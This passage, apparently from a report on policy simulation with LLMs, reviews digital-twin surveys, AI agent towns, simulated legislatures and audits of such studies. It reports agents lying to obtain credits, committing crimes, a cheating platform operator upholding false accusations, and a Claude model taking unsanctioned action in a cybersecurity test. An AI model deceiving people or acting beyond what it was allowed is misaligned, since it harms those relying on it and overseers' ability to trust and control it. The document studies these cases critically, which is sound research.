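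### Predicting the results of experiments

The strongest evidence in favour of simulated citizens comes from a study by Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychology researcher at Harvard, and her colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 American participants. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and the difference between the two groups' average answers is the message's effect. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer as people in both groups and calculated the difference the same way.

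GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of human predictors. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on largely the same experiments, put the correlation at 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies not yet published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that the model was not simply remembering published results. The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of expert forecasters.

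Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation does not measure this exaggeration. Suppose three leaflets about AI scams raise the share of people who spot a scam by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, and an LLM predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is a perfect 1, and a ministry that relied on the predictions would choose the right leaflet. But if the campaign is worth its cost only when it raises the share by at least 5 points, the ministry would wrongly decide to go ahead.

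Park and colleagues found the same pattern in their five experiments, but with much larger exaggeration. The effects simulated with twins built from interviews and surveys were in almost perfect order of size, but were typically 4.9 times too large. With only demographic descriptions, they were typically 8.2 times too large. In one experiment the real effect was close to zero, yet simulations based on demographics produced a clear positive effect and those based on surveys produced a clear negative one. Five experiments are too few to say how often this happens.

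Regulators often need to know for whom a measure works, and LLMs are worse at predicting this than whether it works on average. *The AI interviewer* cites Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction occurs when the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a warning label protects young readers but not old ones.

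### Predicting particular people

For their main test, Park and colleagues used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They repeated the questions two weeks later to see how consistently the same people answered.

| Method of prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
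| LLM with demographic traits | 60.4% |
| LLM with the interview | 69.4% |
| LLM with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic traits, still the usual basis for simulated citizens, did barely better than assuming everybody agrees. Adding the interview and surveys closed two-thirds of the gap between that assumption and people's own consistency. This is a real achievement, and it may not require the full two-hour interview, because a random fifth of it was enough for 67.1%.

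The extra information did not improve predictions in the games with real money. On a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction, the best-informed twins had an average error of 0.29, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The LLM tended to choose as a calculating player would, whatever the person had said in the interview. The interviews therefore helped predict what people would say, but not what they would do with real money at stake. A ministry could have reasonable evidence about whether people approve of a rule but very little about whether they will obey it.

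Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) obtained much worse results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started with a panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. In 19 new studies, 1,784 of these people and their digital twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, responded to the same material, such as news articles they might share or jobs they might apply for. The researchers measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, so on a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.83. They also measured the correlation between the twins' and people's answers to the same question.

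| Information given to the LLM | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no LLM) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 points better than random answers, which get 63%. The 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, which could easily be chance. They improved the correlation more. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A demographic simulation might give both a 3, while the twins might give them 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one point on average, but the twins put the two people in the right order.

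The twins' average answers also missed the group's average by about a third of a standard deviation, which the researchers equate to the error from asking only ten people. Creating more twins wouldn't fix this, since they share the same LLM and tend to be wrong in the same direction. When the polling firm Verasight tested this with a digital-twin system called THESEUS, going from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points (*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*).

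The questions are a more likely explanation for the difference between the two twin studies than newer technology, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did better overall than GPT-4.1. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from a person's other answers to the same survey, and someone's views on religion are a good predictor of their views on family. The funhouse study asked about material that was new to its participants and had little to do with the information in the twins' prompts. The two studies also score accuracy differently, so 72.8% and 0.748 are not directly comparable.

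Questions about a proposed AI rule will usually be more like the second kind. Few people have given an opinion on, say, how long a company should keep records of its chatbot's conversations. Marlar and Ritter write that Gallup will measure how fast accuracy falls as questions become less like those in the original interviews and as the interviews age. Those results would be more useful to a ministry than one overall score.

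Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on real people's answers to each new question. The model needed about 180 respondents to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. Because the twins need no new respondents, they are useful when a question is hard to ask, but a government can easily survey 180 people about a national law.

### How a correct average can hide a wrong minority

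Suppose a government wants to pass a law letting AI decide welfare claims, and is considering adding a right to have a person review the decision. One person in ten has had a claim wrongly rejected by a computer. The table gives invented figures for how many people support each version of the law, in reality and in a simulation.

| | Without review | With review | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
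| Real: wrongly rejected before (10%) | 20% | 50% | +30 |
| Real: everyone else (90%) | 60% | 66% | +6 |
| **Real: whole population** | **56.0%** | **64.4%** | **+8.4** |
| Simulated: wrongly rejected before (10%) | 50% | 53% | +3 |
| Simulated: everyone else (90%) | 58% | 67% | +9 |
| **Simulated: whole population** | **57.2%** | **65.6%** | **+8.4** |

The simulation estimates the overall effect exactly and is off by only 1.2 points on total support. But its results show the right to a review mattering least to people who have been wrongly rejected, when it matters most to them. The simulation overestimates the effect by 3 points for nine-tenths of the population and underestimates it by 27 points for the other tenth, so the errors cancel out in the overall estimate.

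Predicting an effect is also easier than predicting a level of support, because the effect is a difference. If an LLM makes everyone 10 points too favourable to the law in both versions, subtracting one result from the other removes the error. For either quantity, errors about individuals can cancel out. If the LLM turns 50 supporters into opponents and 50 opponents into supporters, the total is unchanged.

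This simulation would pass a test that compares only averages. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* describes a framework, led by the researcher Evan Hadfield, that checks whether an LLM reproduces the spread of opinions within a group, including minority and dissenting views. Even this check wouldn't be enough for the benefits law unless it treated people whose claims were wrongly rejected as a group. Most surveys record age, race and party, but few record whether a computer's decision has harmed the respondent.

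### Which groups the simulations get wrong

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, published its own comparison of simulated and real surveys. Smith (2026) concludes in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that surveys of digital twins estimate the public mood poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

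Both of these errors can arise when an LLM gives each simulated person the most likely answer for their group. For example, suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group support a rule. If the LLM always picks the likelier answer, everyone in the first group supports the rule and nobody in the second does. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100, and the 40% of the first group who oppose the rule disappear. Total support stays at the correct 50%.

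Both twin studies provide evidence of this tendency. The twins in the funhouse study varied less than the real people on 154 of 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, simulated people based only on demographic traits had 70% of the real spread of answers, and their political attitudes aligned with their ideology about twice as closely as real people's do. Using the interviews and surveys raised the spread to 87% and removed more than half of the excess alignment.

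Verasight found nearly the opposite problem with THESEUS, which pulled the answers of every party's supporters towards an even split. THESEUS was off by 6.6 points for the whole population, but by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in finding that twins fail. Like Pew, it found that errors within groups can be large, but the errors run in different directions, so a correction that fixed one system could make the other worse.

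THESEUS was much more accurate on familiar questions. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points. A company could honestly advertise the first two results, but a buyer with a question about an obscure regulation would learn little from them.

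The findings also differ on who is misrepresented. Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants, whereas Pew found larger errors for Republicans. Both findings could be true because the *Nature* study tested predictions of how much a message changes people's answers, while Pew compared the answers themselves. An LLM that consistently misjudges what Republicans think could still predict how a message changes their answers.

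The twins in the funhouse study were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Richer data may reduce such gaps. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 2.7 points for the best twins and 6.9 points for demographic simulations. People's own consistency varied by 3.5 points between education groups, which may explain all of the twins' remaining gap. However, the study's participants were all English-speaking Americans. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* describes earlier forecasts of opinion as typically strongest in Western, English-speaking and richer countries, which is a problem for simulating the world's views on AI.

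### Asking an AI what people think of AI

Several of the funhouse results bear on AI policy. The twins were more willing than the people they were modelled on to accept algorithms in hiring, and they considered targeted online advertising less intrusive. They also rated ideas as less creative because the ideas came from humans. A ministry that used these twins to test a law on automated hiring would therefore probably underestimate how many people object to it.

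The bias doesn't always favour companies. The twins also supported government regulation of hidden fees more than people did. Peng and colleagues suggest that such leanings come from the LLM's training data, its later training on human feedback, or the developer's standing instructions. Whichever it is, a company's decisions about how its chatbot should behave can end up unnoticed in an estimate of public opinion.

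Digital twins also answer factual questions too accurately. They tended to give perfect answers, for example on fees and surcharges. Disclosure laws are meant for people who don't already have the information, so a simulated public that has it would make such a law look pointless.

People often stick with whatever option is already selected, so the effect of rules about consent to data collection depends heavily on whether people must opt in or opt out. The twins showed a strong preference for the preselected option in a famous experiment from 2003, but not in a new experiment on the same effect. Peng and colleagues think the LLM had probably learned the famous result from its training data. A modeller who checked the twins only against classic experiments would conclude that they behave like people, and would then mispredict how people respond to a new consent form.

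### What pollsters will and won't use them for

Pew says that real people answer its surveys and that it does not use AI to "create or model synthetic public opinion" (Deane, 2026). Gallup is more open to simulated answers, but Marlar and Ritter promise that it will never present them as human answers, include them in its published estimates of public opinion, or use them to replace people in its long-running surveys. They see more potential in using simulation to test draft questions and explore how groups might react before a full survey.

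This is a sensible limit, because a real survey follows and can catch the errors. If an LLM predicts that a question will confuse older people, the pollster can ask some older people. Bickley recommends a similar role in research, and notes that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. Gallup also lists simulating hard-to-reach groups as a possible use, which is riskier. Simulation would save the most effort with these groups, but pollsters have the fewest real answers from them to check it against.

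To go further and report simulated support for a rule, a ministry would first need to test the same system on recent questions about similar rules, with separate results for the groups the rule affects most. None of the studies above includes such a test for AI regulation. Even then, the ministry would have a prediction of what people would say, and whether predicted consent can count as consent is a separate question.

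The public would also find it hard to object. The funhouse researchers have published their data and code, so anyone can repeat their analysis. A commercial system may publish neither, and Bickley warns that LLM companies can change or withdraw a model without notice, which may make it impossible to rerun an old result. A person answering an ordinary survey can at least give an unexpected answer, but a woman whose benefit claim a computer once wrongly rejected has no way of knowing that her simulated counterpart approved of the new law, or of changing that answer.

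## Towns and legislatures of AI agents

In an agent society, LLM agents act under a rule for days or weeks and can break it, report one another or vote to change it, whereas simulated citizens only answer questions about a rule. Researchers have used these societies to compare constitutions, punishments and ways of running a debate.

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example. Its agents share a resource, such as a fishery, that collapses if they take too much. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that the resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of LLM and scenario. It lasted longer when Piatti and colleagues prompted each agent to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as it did.

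### Five towns with the same laws

In 2026, Emergence AI, a start-up that sells AI to businesses, ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days each, which it described in its own report, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). Each town had ten agents, whose roles, such as scientist, explorer and conflict mediator, were the same in every town. The agents moved between more than 40 places, kept diaries, published blog posts and followed real news from the internet. Their energy fell constantly, and an agent whose energy reached zero died. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by persuading the others to vote them a grant.

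Every town starts with the same five-article constitution. It requires agents to vote, for example, and they can amend it if 70% of them agree. None of the articles mentions violence or theft. Agents learn that these are crimes from their prompts and from the descriptions of the tools they use to act. But the prompts also give them a reason to commit crimes, because each agent needs "Influence" and punching someone is one of the listed ways to regain it. Agents can file complaints at the police station, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that these had no effect. The company wanted to see whether agents would obey rules that nobody enforced.

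Only the LLM differed between towns. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's blog post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the other figures come from the report.

| LLM | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |
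| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (within 4 days) | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within 7 days) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each row describes a single run. Akkil and colleagues say they ran every town several times with the same broad outcome, but they don't give the number of runs and have released logs only for those in the table. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who worked from the released material, count one run per town. The blog post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town's run, but a breakdown in the report adds up to 237.

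Fortune (2026) presented the towns as a test of what kind of world each AI builds. The report itself warns against ranking the models on this evidence, partly because the company chose cheap ones instead of each developer's best.

A ranking would also depend on what counts as bad behaviour. Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, at 18. Agents there repeatedly begged for credits, saying they had none and were about to shut down, when the town's ledger showed they had some. The 18 lies come from fewer incidents, because one false plea sent to five neighbours counts as five. The company rates governance in this town as "strong", yet 98% of its votes were in favour, which counts as rubber-stamping on the company's own scale. Gemini's town had by far the most crimes, but all its agents survived.

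Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the logs of Grok's town and found that its agents had apparently died because they ran out of energy, rather than because of lawlessness. In their own version of the town, agents died with unspent credits because they had stopped recharging. All the agents in GPT-5-mini's town also died, although they committed hardly any crimes.

### The same town, run many times

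The company has not published the program that runs the towns. Hyland-Wood and colleagues asked for it in October 2026 and had received no answer when they finished their paper. They built their own smaller version from the released prompts and logs. Their simulation has ten agents in the same roles but lasts only two or three simulated days. They used only Grok, because its town had been so violent, and ran a newer model because the original is no longer available.

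In three runs with identical rules, crimes ranged from 0 to 33 and survivors from 2 to 7. Someone who saw only one run could have called the town peaceful or violent, depending on which run it was.

The researchers then compared four ways of dealing with crime, running each five times. They had already raised the rewards for crime until a town without enforcement produced at least ten crimes a day. The amount of crime therefore largely reflects their settings, and only the differences between the four approaches could be informative.

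| Rule | Crimes in five runs | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment if witnesses can prove a reported crime | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment if a tamper-proof record proves it | 260 | 9 |
| The program blocks every criminal action | 0 | 0 |

Punishment seems to have cut crime by half or more among agents other than one called Anchor, although total crime, including Anchor's, was higher with punishment. Anchor is the conflict mediator, but its role description includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and it committed about 90% of all crimes in this study. In a later study, where agents could report crimes from anywhere, Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments. Punished agents typically committed their next crime one simulated hour later.

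Both readings of the table are uncertain. Under the rule with the tamper-proof record, one run had two crimes and another had 123, so a difference of about 70 between totals could easily be due to chance. The agents' prompts also stated how likely a reported crime was to be proved. Few crimes were reported, so the other agents may have been responding more to this warning than to any punishment.

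The program blocks the action whatever the agent decides, so the zero in the last row would have been the same with any LLM. It shows that the software works. Runs in which the program allowed a limited number of each crime were more informative. In one of them, agents used up the permitted acts of intimidation and moved on to punching. That could give a regulator reason to check whether banning one practice will push AI agents towards another.

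### A parliament with a charter in its prompts

Srinivasan and Patapati (2025), in *Democracy-in-Silico*, varied the institutions themselves. Their simulated society has 17 agents, including ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister and a mediator. Over ten legislative sessions, it faces a 40% budget shortfall, then a water shortage and rumours that a council member is diverting supplies to allies. The agents have painful pasts, hidden agendas and "triggers" that make them lose their composure.

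The researchers could change the electoral system, the constitution and the way agents debate. The electoral system is either first-past-the-post or proportional representation. The constitution is either a minimal charter or a fuller one that requires minority participation, open trade-offs and priority for public welfare. Debates are either free or led by the mediator, which looks for compromises.

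The main measure is a "Power-Preservation Index". A program scans speeches, bills and news reports for eight kinds of power-seeking language, such as a proposal to ban the minority party from a debate. It rates the severity of each instance and combines the ratings into a score.

| | Minimal charter, free debate | Fuller charter, free debate | Fuller charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
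| Citizens' welfare (score) | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that institutional design can keep a society of AI agents behaving well. The differences between set-ups are large compared with the variation between runs of the same set-up, but the researchers ran each set-up only a few times.

However, the researchers gave the fuller charter to the legislators and the prime minister as text in their prompts. They told these agents to respect minorities and the public interest, then counted how often the agents talked about suppressing minorities. The drop from 1.85 to 0.92 may show only that the LLM follows instructions. A constitution normally also constrains politicians who would like to ignore it. To test that, the program would have to reject unconstitutional bills from legislators whose prompts had not changed.

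The comparison is also incomplete. All three columns use first-past-the-post, so they provide no evidence about proportional representation. None combines the mediator with the minimal charter, so it is unclear whether mediation helps without the fuller charter.

*Law in Silico* (2025) simulates people deciding whether to break the law. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that in its one-off decisions, fewer agents chose crime when they expected more severe punishment. The paper also concludes that a complete, transparent and efficient legal system protects vulnerable people, and it credits LLMs with strong legal knowledge. That knowledge is also a reason for doubt, because an LLM that has read a great deal about deterrence may be repeating the theory. Research on real offenders finds that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. Anchor, which had a lasting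 role and many chances to offend, ignored punishment.

### Stand-ins for people, or samples of AI

The agents in *Law in Silico* stand in for humans, so a result about them is useful only if people would behave similarly. The surveys of simulated citizens gave little reason to assume that people would do so under new rules. The agents in Emergence AI's towns can be samples of the AI systems that somebody wants to govern. *Democracy-in-Silico* mixes the two uses by giving its agents human traumas and then drawing conclusions about future AI societies.

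Treating agents as samples of AI has advantages. Suppose an online marketplace plans to admit AI sellers and wants to know whether a fine will stop them from making false claims about stock. If the sellers will run on Claude, the marketplace can test Claude, and it doesn't matter whether Claude behaves like a human shopkeeper. The marketplace can also run the same agents from the same starting point with and without the fine, as many times as it likes, which nobody could do with the British population in March 2020.

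The marketplace would still have to test the right version of the model. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of a real incident in which a Claude model took unsanctioned action during a cybersecurity test. The model from the incident began the attack in 83% of the replays, while newer Claude models did so in 0 to 13%. A rule tested on older agents may therefore be too strict or too loose for newer ones.

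Agents' behaviour also depends on their prompts and the setting. In the rebuilt town, Anchor's role description produced most of the crime when Grok played the part. In Emergence AI's mixed town, Gemini played Anchor and committed only three of the 237 crimes in the report's breakdown, while two other Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216. Neither the role nor the model is enough to predict how an agent will behave. The agents' prompts also tell them that they live in "Emergence World, an agent civilization". Hyland-Wood and colleagues decline to call Anchor's crimes a failure of the model, since they were moves in a game. An LLM might burn down a library in a game but never damage a real one, or it might behave well in a game because it recognises a test.

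It is hard to identify why agents behaved differently in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed one. The company's blog post suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But one agent, Kade, committed all three crimes, each against Flora, who had burned down Kade's home twice. That looks more like retaliation than a change of norms, and nobody in Claude's own town had given Kade a reason to retaliate. Grok agents' rate of violations fell from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to calmer neighbours. But the three Grok agents in the mixed town had only three of the ten roles, which may explain part of the fall. Rerunning the town with the models in different roles would help to separate these explanations.

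Despite these problems, there is a good case for testing rules on AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) argues that agents are beginning to trade with one another faster than people can supervise. Without deliberate design, it argues, a large agent economy is likely to emerge on its own, closely tied to the human one, with risks of financial instability and greater inequality. It recommends designing these markets in advance, for instance with auctions that share out resources fairly and systems that make agents accountable.

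Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested one such design choice. They divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform. There were no crimes when that organisation was honest, but when it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agent and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against the others. The same cheating achieved nothing when every organisation checked each action for itself.

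Most of this followed from how the researchers had programmed the cheating and the checks, and they invented the record system they tested. The agents' reactions were less predictable. The researchers had expected the victims to stop filing useless reports or to strike back, but the victims filed more reports on the second day than the first. No agent proposed expelling a member of the cheating organisation. If other LLMs behave the same way, a market of AI agents can't rely on its members to notice a corrupt operator, but so far the evidence comes from one LLM over two simulated days.

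### An audit of 576 simulations

In 2025, Larooij and Törnberg reviewed the research on societies of LLM agents and found that many studies had judged their simulations by whether the agents seemed believable. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) goes further and checks individual studies against six requirements, whose initials make up the name:

- **Profile:** the agents differ from one another.
- **Interaction:** they respond to each other directly, and don't just read summaries of what others did.
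- **Memory:** they keep and update what they have learned.
- **Minimal control:** the instructions don't tell them to produce the result.
- **Unawareness:** they can't tell what the experiment is testing.
- **Realism:** the researchers compare the results with data about real people, and not only with a theory.

The audit covers 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. It found that 91.1% of them broke at least one principle and only 14 met all six. The rest left out too much information to be judged.

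To test unawareness, the auditors gave six recent LLMs the instructions from each study and asked them to work out what the study was about. The LLMs were right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older LLMs in a pilot with 39 papers. The two sets of studies differ, but the auditors plausibly worry that as LLMs learn more about social science, they become worse at playing people who have never heard of it.

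The test for minimal control is less reliable. The auditors asked the same six LLMs whether each set of instructions steered the agents unnecessarily. On average, the LLMs flagged 50.6% of the sets, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. A comparison with human judgements showed that the LLMs tended to misclassify ordinary personality traits as steering, so the average may be too high.

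The auditors also reran five published simulations after removing the flaws they had found:

| Simulation | What the auditors changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading a list | "Balanced" groups of three fell from 61% to 34% |
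| Passing on a message | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message changed faster |
| Following the crowd | Agents discussed a question instead of reading a count of others' answers | Agents switched answers less often |
| Making friends | Agents talked to each other instead of reading how many friends each had | A few agents still gathered many of the friendships |

The fake-news study is the clearest example of researchers partly writing a result into the prompt. In the original instructions, they told agents to believe information more readily if it fitted their existing views, and they then reported how such beliefs spread.

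In the second study, a group of three is balanced if, for example, all three are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. The original agents could read who liked whom, and some of them mentioned the psychological theory the study was testing. When agents had to infer relationships from conversation, they often stayed friends with two agents who were enemies, which the theory counts as unbalanced. The original figure of 61% was not strong evidence for the theory, because five of the eight possible patterns are balanced, so deciding each pair's relationship by coin toss would give 62.5% on average.

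According to the audit's summary, reported effects "often vanish or reverse" under better conditions. Its reruns gave more mixed results, since a third of the agents still believed the fake news and the friendship pattern survived. The auditors chose these five studies because each broke a principle and had released its code, so the reruns don't show how many of the other 571 studies would have different results.

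The audit includes ten studies of open-ended agent societies like Emergence AI's, and their results are unusual. All that reported enough detail met the first three principles, and most met the unawareness test, probably because a town with no set task gives an LLM little to recognise. None met the realism requirement. That failure matters for claims about people, but much less if the agents are treated as samples of AI. The audit excludes studies that only describe how AI societies behave.

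### One personality in three formats

A simulation could meet all six principles and still depend on details that nobody thought important. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, using one of the simplest games in social science. Two agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for points, and in each round each agent chooses to cooperate or defect.

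The researchers told every agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its points. They wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, keeping the meaning the same. Both players in a game received the same format, and each version ran 30 times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, agents given the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the paragraph.

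A study of trust between AI agents could therefore have reported that they mostly cooperate or mostly defect, depending on a choice of format that few papers would mention. The gap also varied by LLM, from about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 with DeepSeek V3.2, so a team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format made no difference.

Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in moral terms made agents more cooperative, while changing how they saw the record of earlier rounds did very little.

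Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network where 100 agents argued about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. The agents never changed their minds, but they chose whether to post, reply or share. In the network that mixed the two sides most, 46% of interactions were between agents on the same side. With slightly more clustering at the start, the share rose to 54%. The share was 76% when supporters of regulation had the most connections and 69% when opponents did. How often agents were active made no significant difference.

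A regulator can use a result's sensitivity to clustering to judge where the result applies, because real social networks differ in how clustered they are. But if the result changes with the format of the agents' descriptions, the simulation is at fault, since real people don't become less trusting when someone describes them in bullet points. When the agents stand for real AI systems, format could matter, because companies will have to choose some format for their agents' instructions, and the test should use the formats they actually choose.

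### Matching the claim to the audit

Ye and colleagues propose that the strength of a claim should depend on how thoroughly researchers have tested it. Someone who uses a simulation to find ideas needs only to show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, run or LLM. Someone who claims to explain why something happens has to vary the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction and the environment. Policy advice needs the most testing, especially in areas such as public health or finance.

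The TRAILS checklist separates changes to a simulation's design, such as a different LLM or network, from changes to how the same design is worded or formatted. Researchers first state their claim and decide which changes should not affect it. They then make the changes and report whether the claim is robust, holds only under certain conditions, depends on the implementation or remains uncertain.

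Ye and colleagues accept that all research is sensitive to its methods, but point out that other fields have developed standard ways of checking for this, while research on LLM societies has few. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, likewise calls for shared benchmarks and open data, and warns against using unvalidated simulations where the stakes are high.

Another objection is cost, since nobody can test every combination of choices. Ye and colleagues suggest testing the choices most likely to affect the claim and stating which ones remain untested. Simulations of small societies can be cheap to repeat. Hyland-Wood and colleagues completed 79 main runs, and in one study they capped the cost of some runs at $14 each.

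A more serious objection is that LLM agents aren't people, so no amount of testing can make their behaviour evidence about human society. Ye and colleagues accept that even a robust result is weaker than evidence from people. An unrealistic simulation can give the same wrong answer in every format, so the audit is better at ruling claims out than at establishing them.

By this standard, Emergence AI's towns adequately support the modest claim that the same laws can have very different results with different LLMs. Akkil and colleagues describe their findings as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models. Supporting their stronger suggestion, that neighbours change how an agent behaves, would require repeated runs with the roles exchanged. They also recommend testing AI systems in realistic mixtures before certifying them as safe. That is sensible even without proof that norms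 spread between agents, because testing one model alone can't show how it responds to harmful acts by other models, such as arson.

The company's blog post goes further and concludes that formally verified safety systems, whose properties developers can prove mathematically, must become a foundation of future AI. The report bases this conclusion mostly on theoretical work about the limits of training and filtering, and the five towns add little evidence for it. Outsiders can read the towns' prompts and logs and dispute the company's interpretation. But without the original program and the retired version of Grok, they can't rerun the town that died out in four days to see whether it would die out again.

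## Simulations built with the people who use them or live under them

Alex Donaldson raised his objections to the foot-and-mouth models after the government had announced the cull. Supporters of participatory modelling try to hear such objections earlier by involving the officials who will use the results, or the people who will live under the resulting rule, while the model is still easy to change. These participants can correct the modellers' facts and argue about what counts as a good result.

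### From 100 simulated students to a crowd of 13,000

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with five officials in charge of a university's emergency planning and crisis communication. For recurring events, the officials usually started from the previous year's plan and discussed what to improve. They did not promise to use the simulation.

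The officials' first concern was misinformation, so the researchers had 100 LLM agents play students who received a lockdown announcement and posted about it online. The officials doubted that this was useful because they couldn't check it against real rumours, which spread through private chat channels and among people overseas, where the university couldn't see them. They were right to be wary, because the researchers had included a tendency to misread messages in the agents' descriptions, which partly determined how much misunderstanding there would be.

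The researchers and officials switched to simulating an evacuation of the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year in a stadium where anyone can watch the crowd. The first version had 500 agents and a simplified layout, and the officials quickly listed what was missing, including aisles, bottlenecks and the volunteers who direct people. One official asked whether the researchers had thought about people with disabilities, who might need an exit with a ramp.

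The next version had 3,000 agents and all of these features, and the officials started using it to plan. One official noticed that students heading for distant exits collided long before reaching them, which suggested that volunteers should step in earlier. The team also showed recordings to volunteers training for the ceremony in May 2025.

That version included only students and volunteers. At the real ceremony, more than half of the crowd were family and friends, and the worst congestion formed near their seats as graduates went to find them. The volunteers had therefore trained on a simulation that left out a major cause of congestion and that nobody had yet compared with a real ceremony. The researchers then added families, bringing the total to about 13,000 agents. In this final version, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sets the agents' destinations and writes their messages, while ordinary code moves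 them and prevents collisions.

### What the officials could check

In June 2025, three of the officials judged that the simulated crowd left the stadium much as real crowds do. One said that it matched the 20 minutes they had all watched in May, which gave them "some baseline trust". This is closer to calibration than to validation, the term Li and colleagues use, because they had added the families after watching the same ceremony. A stricter test would forecast how long each part of the stadium will take to empty at the next ceremony, and then time it.

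Nobody could check the simulated emergencies. The officials trusted the model on a routine exit and extended that trust to storms and bomb threats, which the researchers call a "trust bootstrap". This explains why officials came to use the simulation, but doesn't make the simulated emergencies more accurate. Frightened people may run, freeze or ignore a volunteer. Li and colleagues accept that people could behave quite differently under threat, and warn that users may overlook a model's errors as they come to trust it.

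In August 2025, the team compared ways of evacuating the stadium by how long it took 80% of the agents to leave, a measure the officials already used. Moving the volunteers, one of the officials' main ideas, made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23% in severe weather. An official suggested a gate behind the stage, but it did less well in the simulation and the team dropped it.

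The officials revised the guidance for volunteers, who now learn to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is in one part of the stadium. They also wrote separate procedures for different types of emergency. The proposal for a northwest exit had the clearest numerical support, but it went to a feasibility review. The officials could change training and procedures themselves, while a new exit needed other people's approval. Even the new procedures have limits, because the police take command when there is a bomb threat or a shooter.

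While watching a simulated storm with 13,000 agents, one official brought up bomb threats. Planners don't need a simulation to see that a storm and a bomb call for different procedures, but they can easily overlook the obvious. This is a good example of exploration, since the idea can be judged without trusting the simulation. The case for the northwest exit depends much more on the model, though it may not depend on the LLM, because a conventional crowd model might have found the same bottleneck. Li and colleagues leave that comparison to future research, along with whether any of the changes make people safer.

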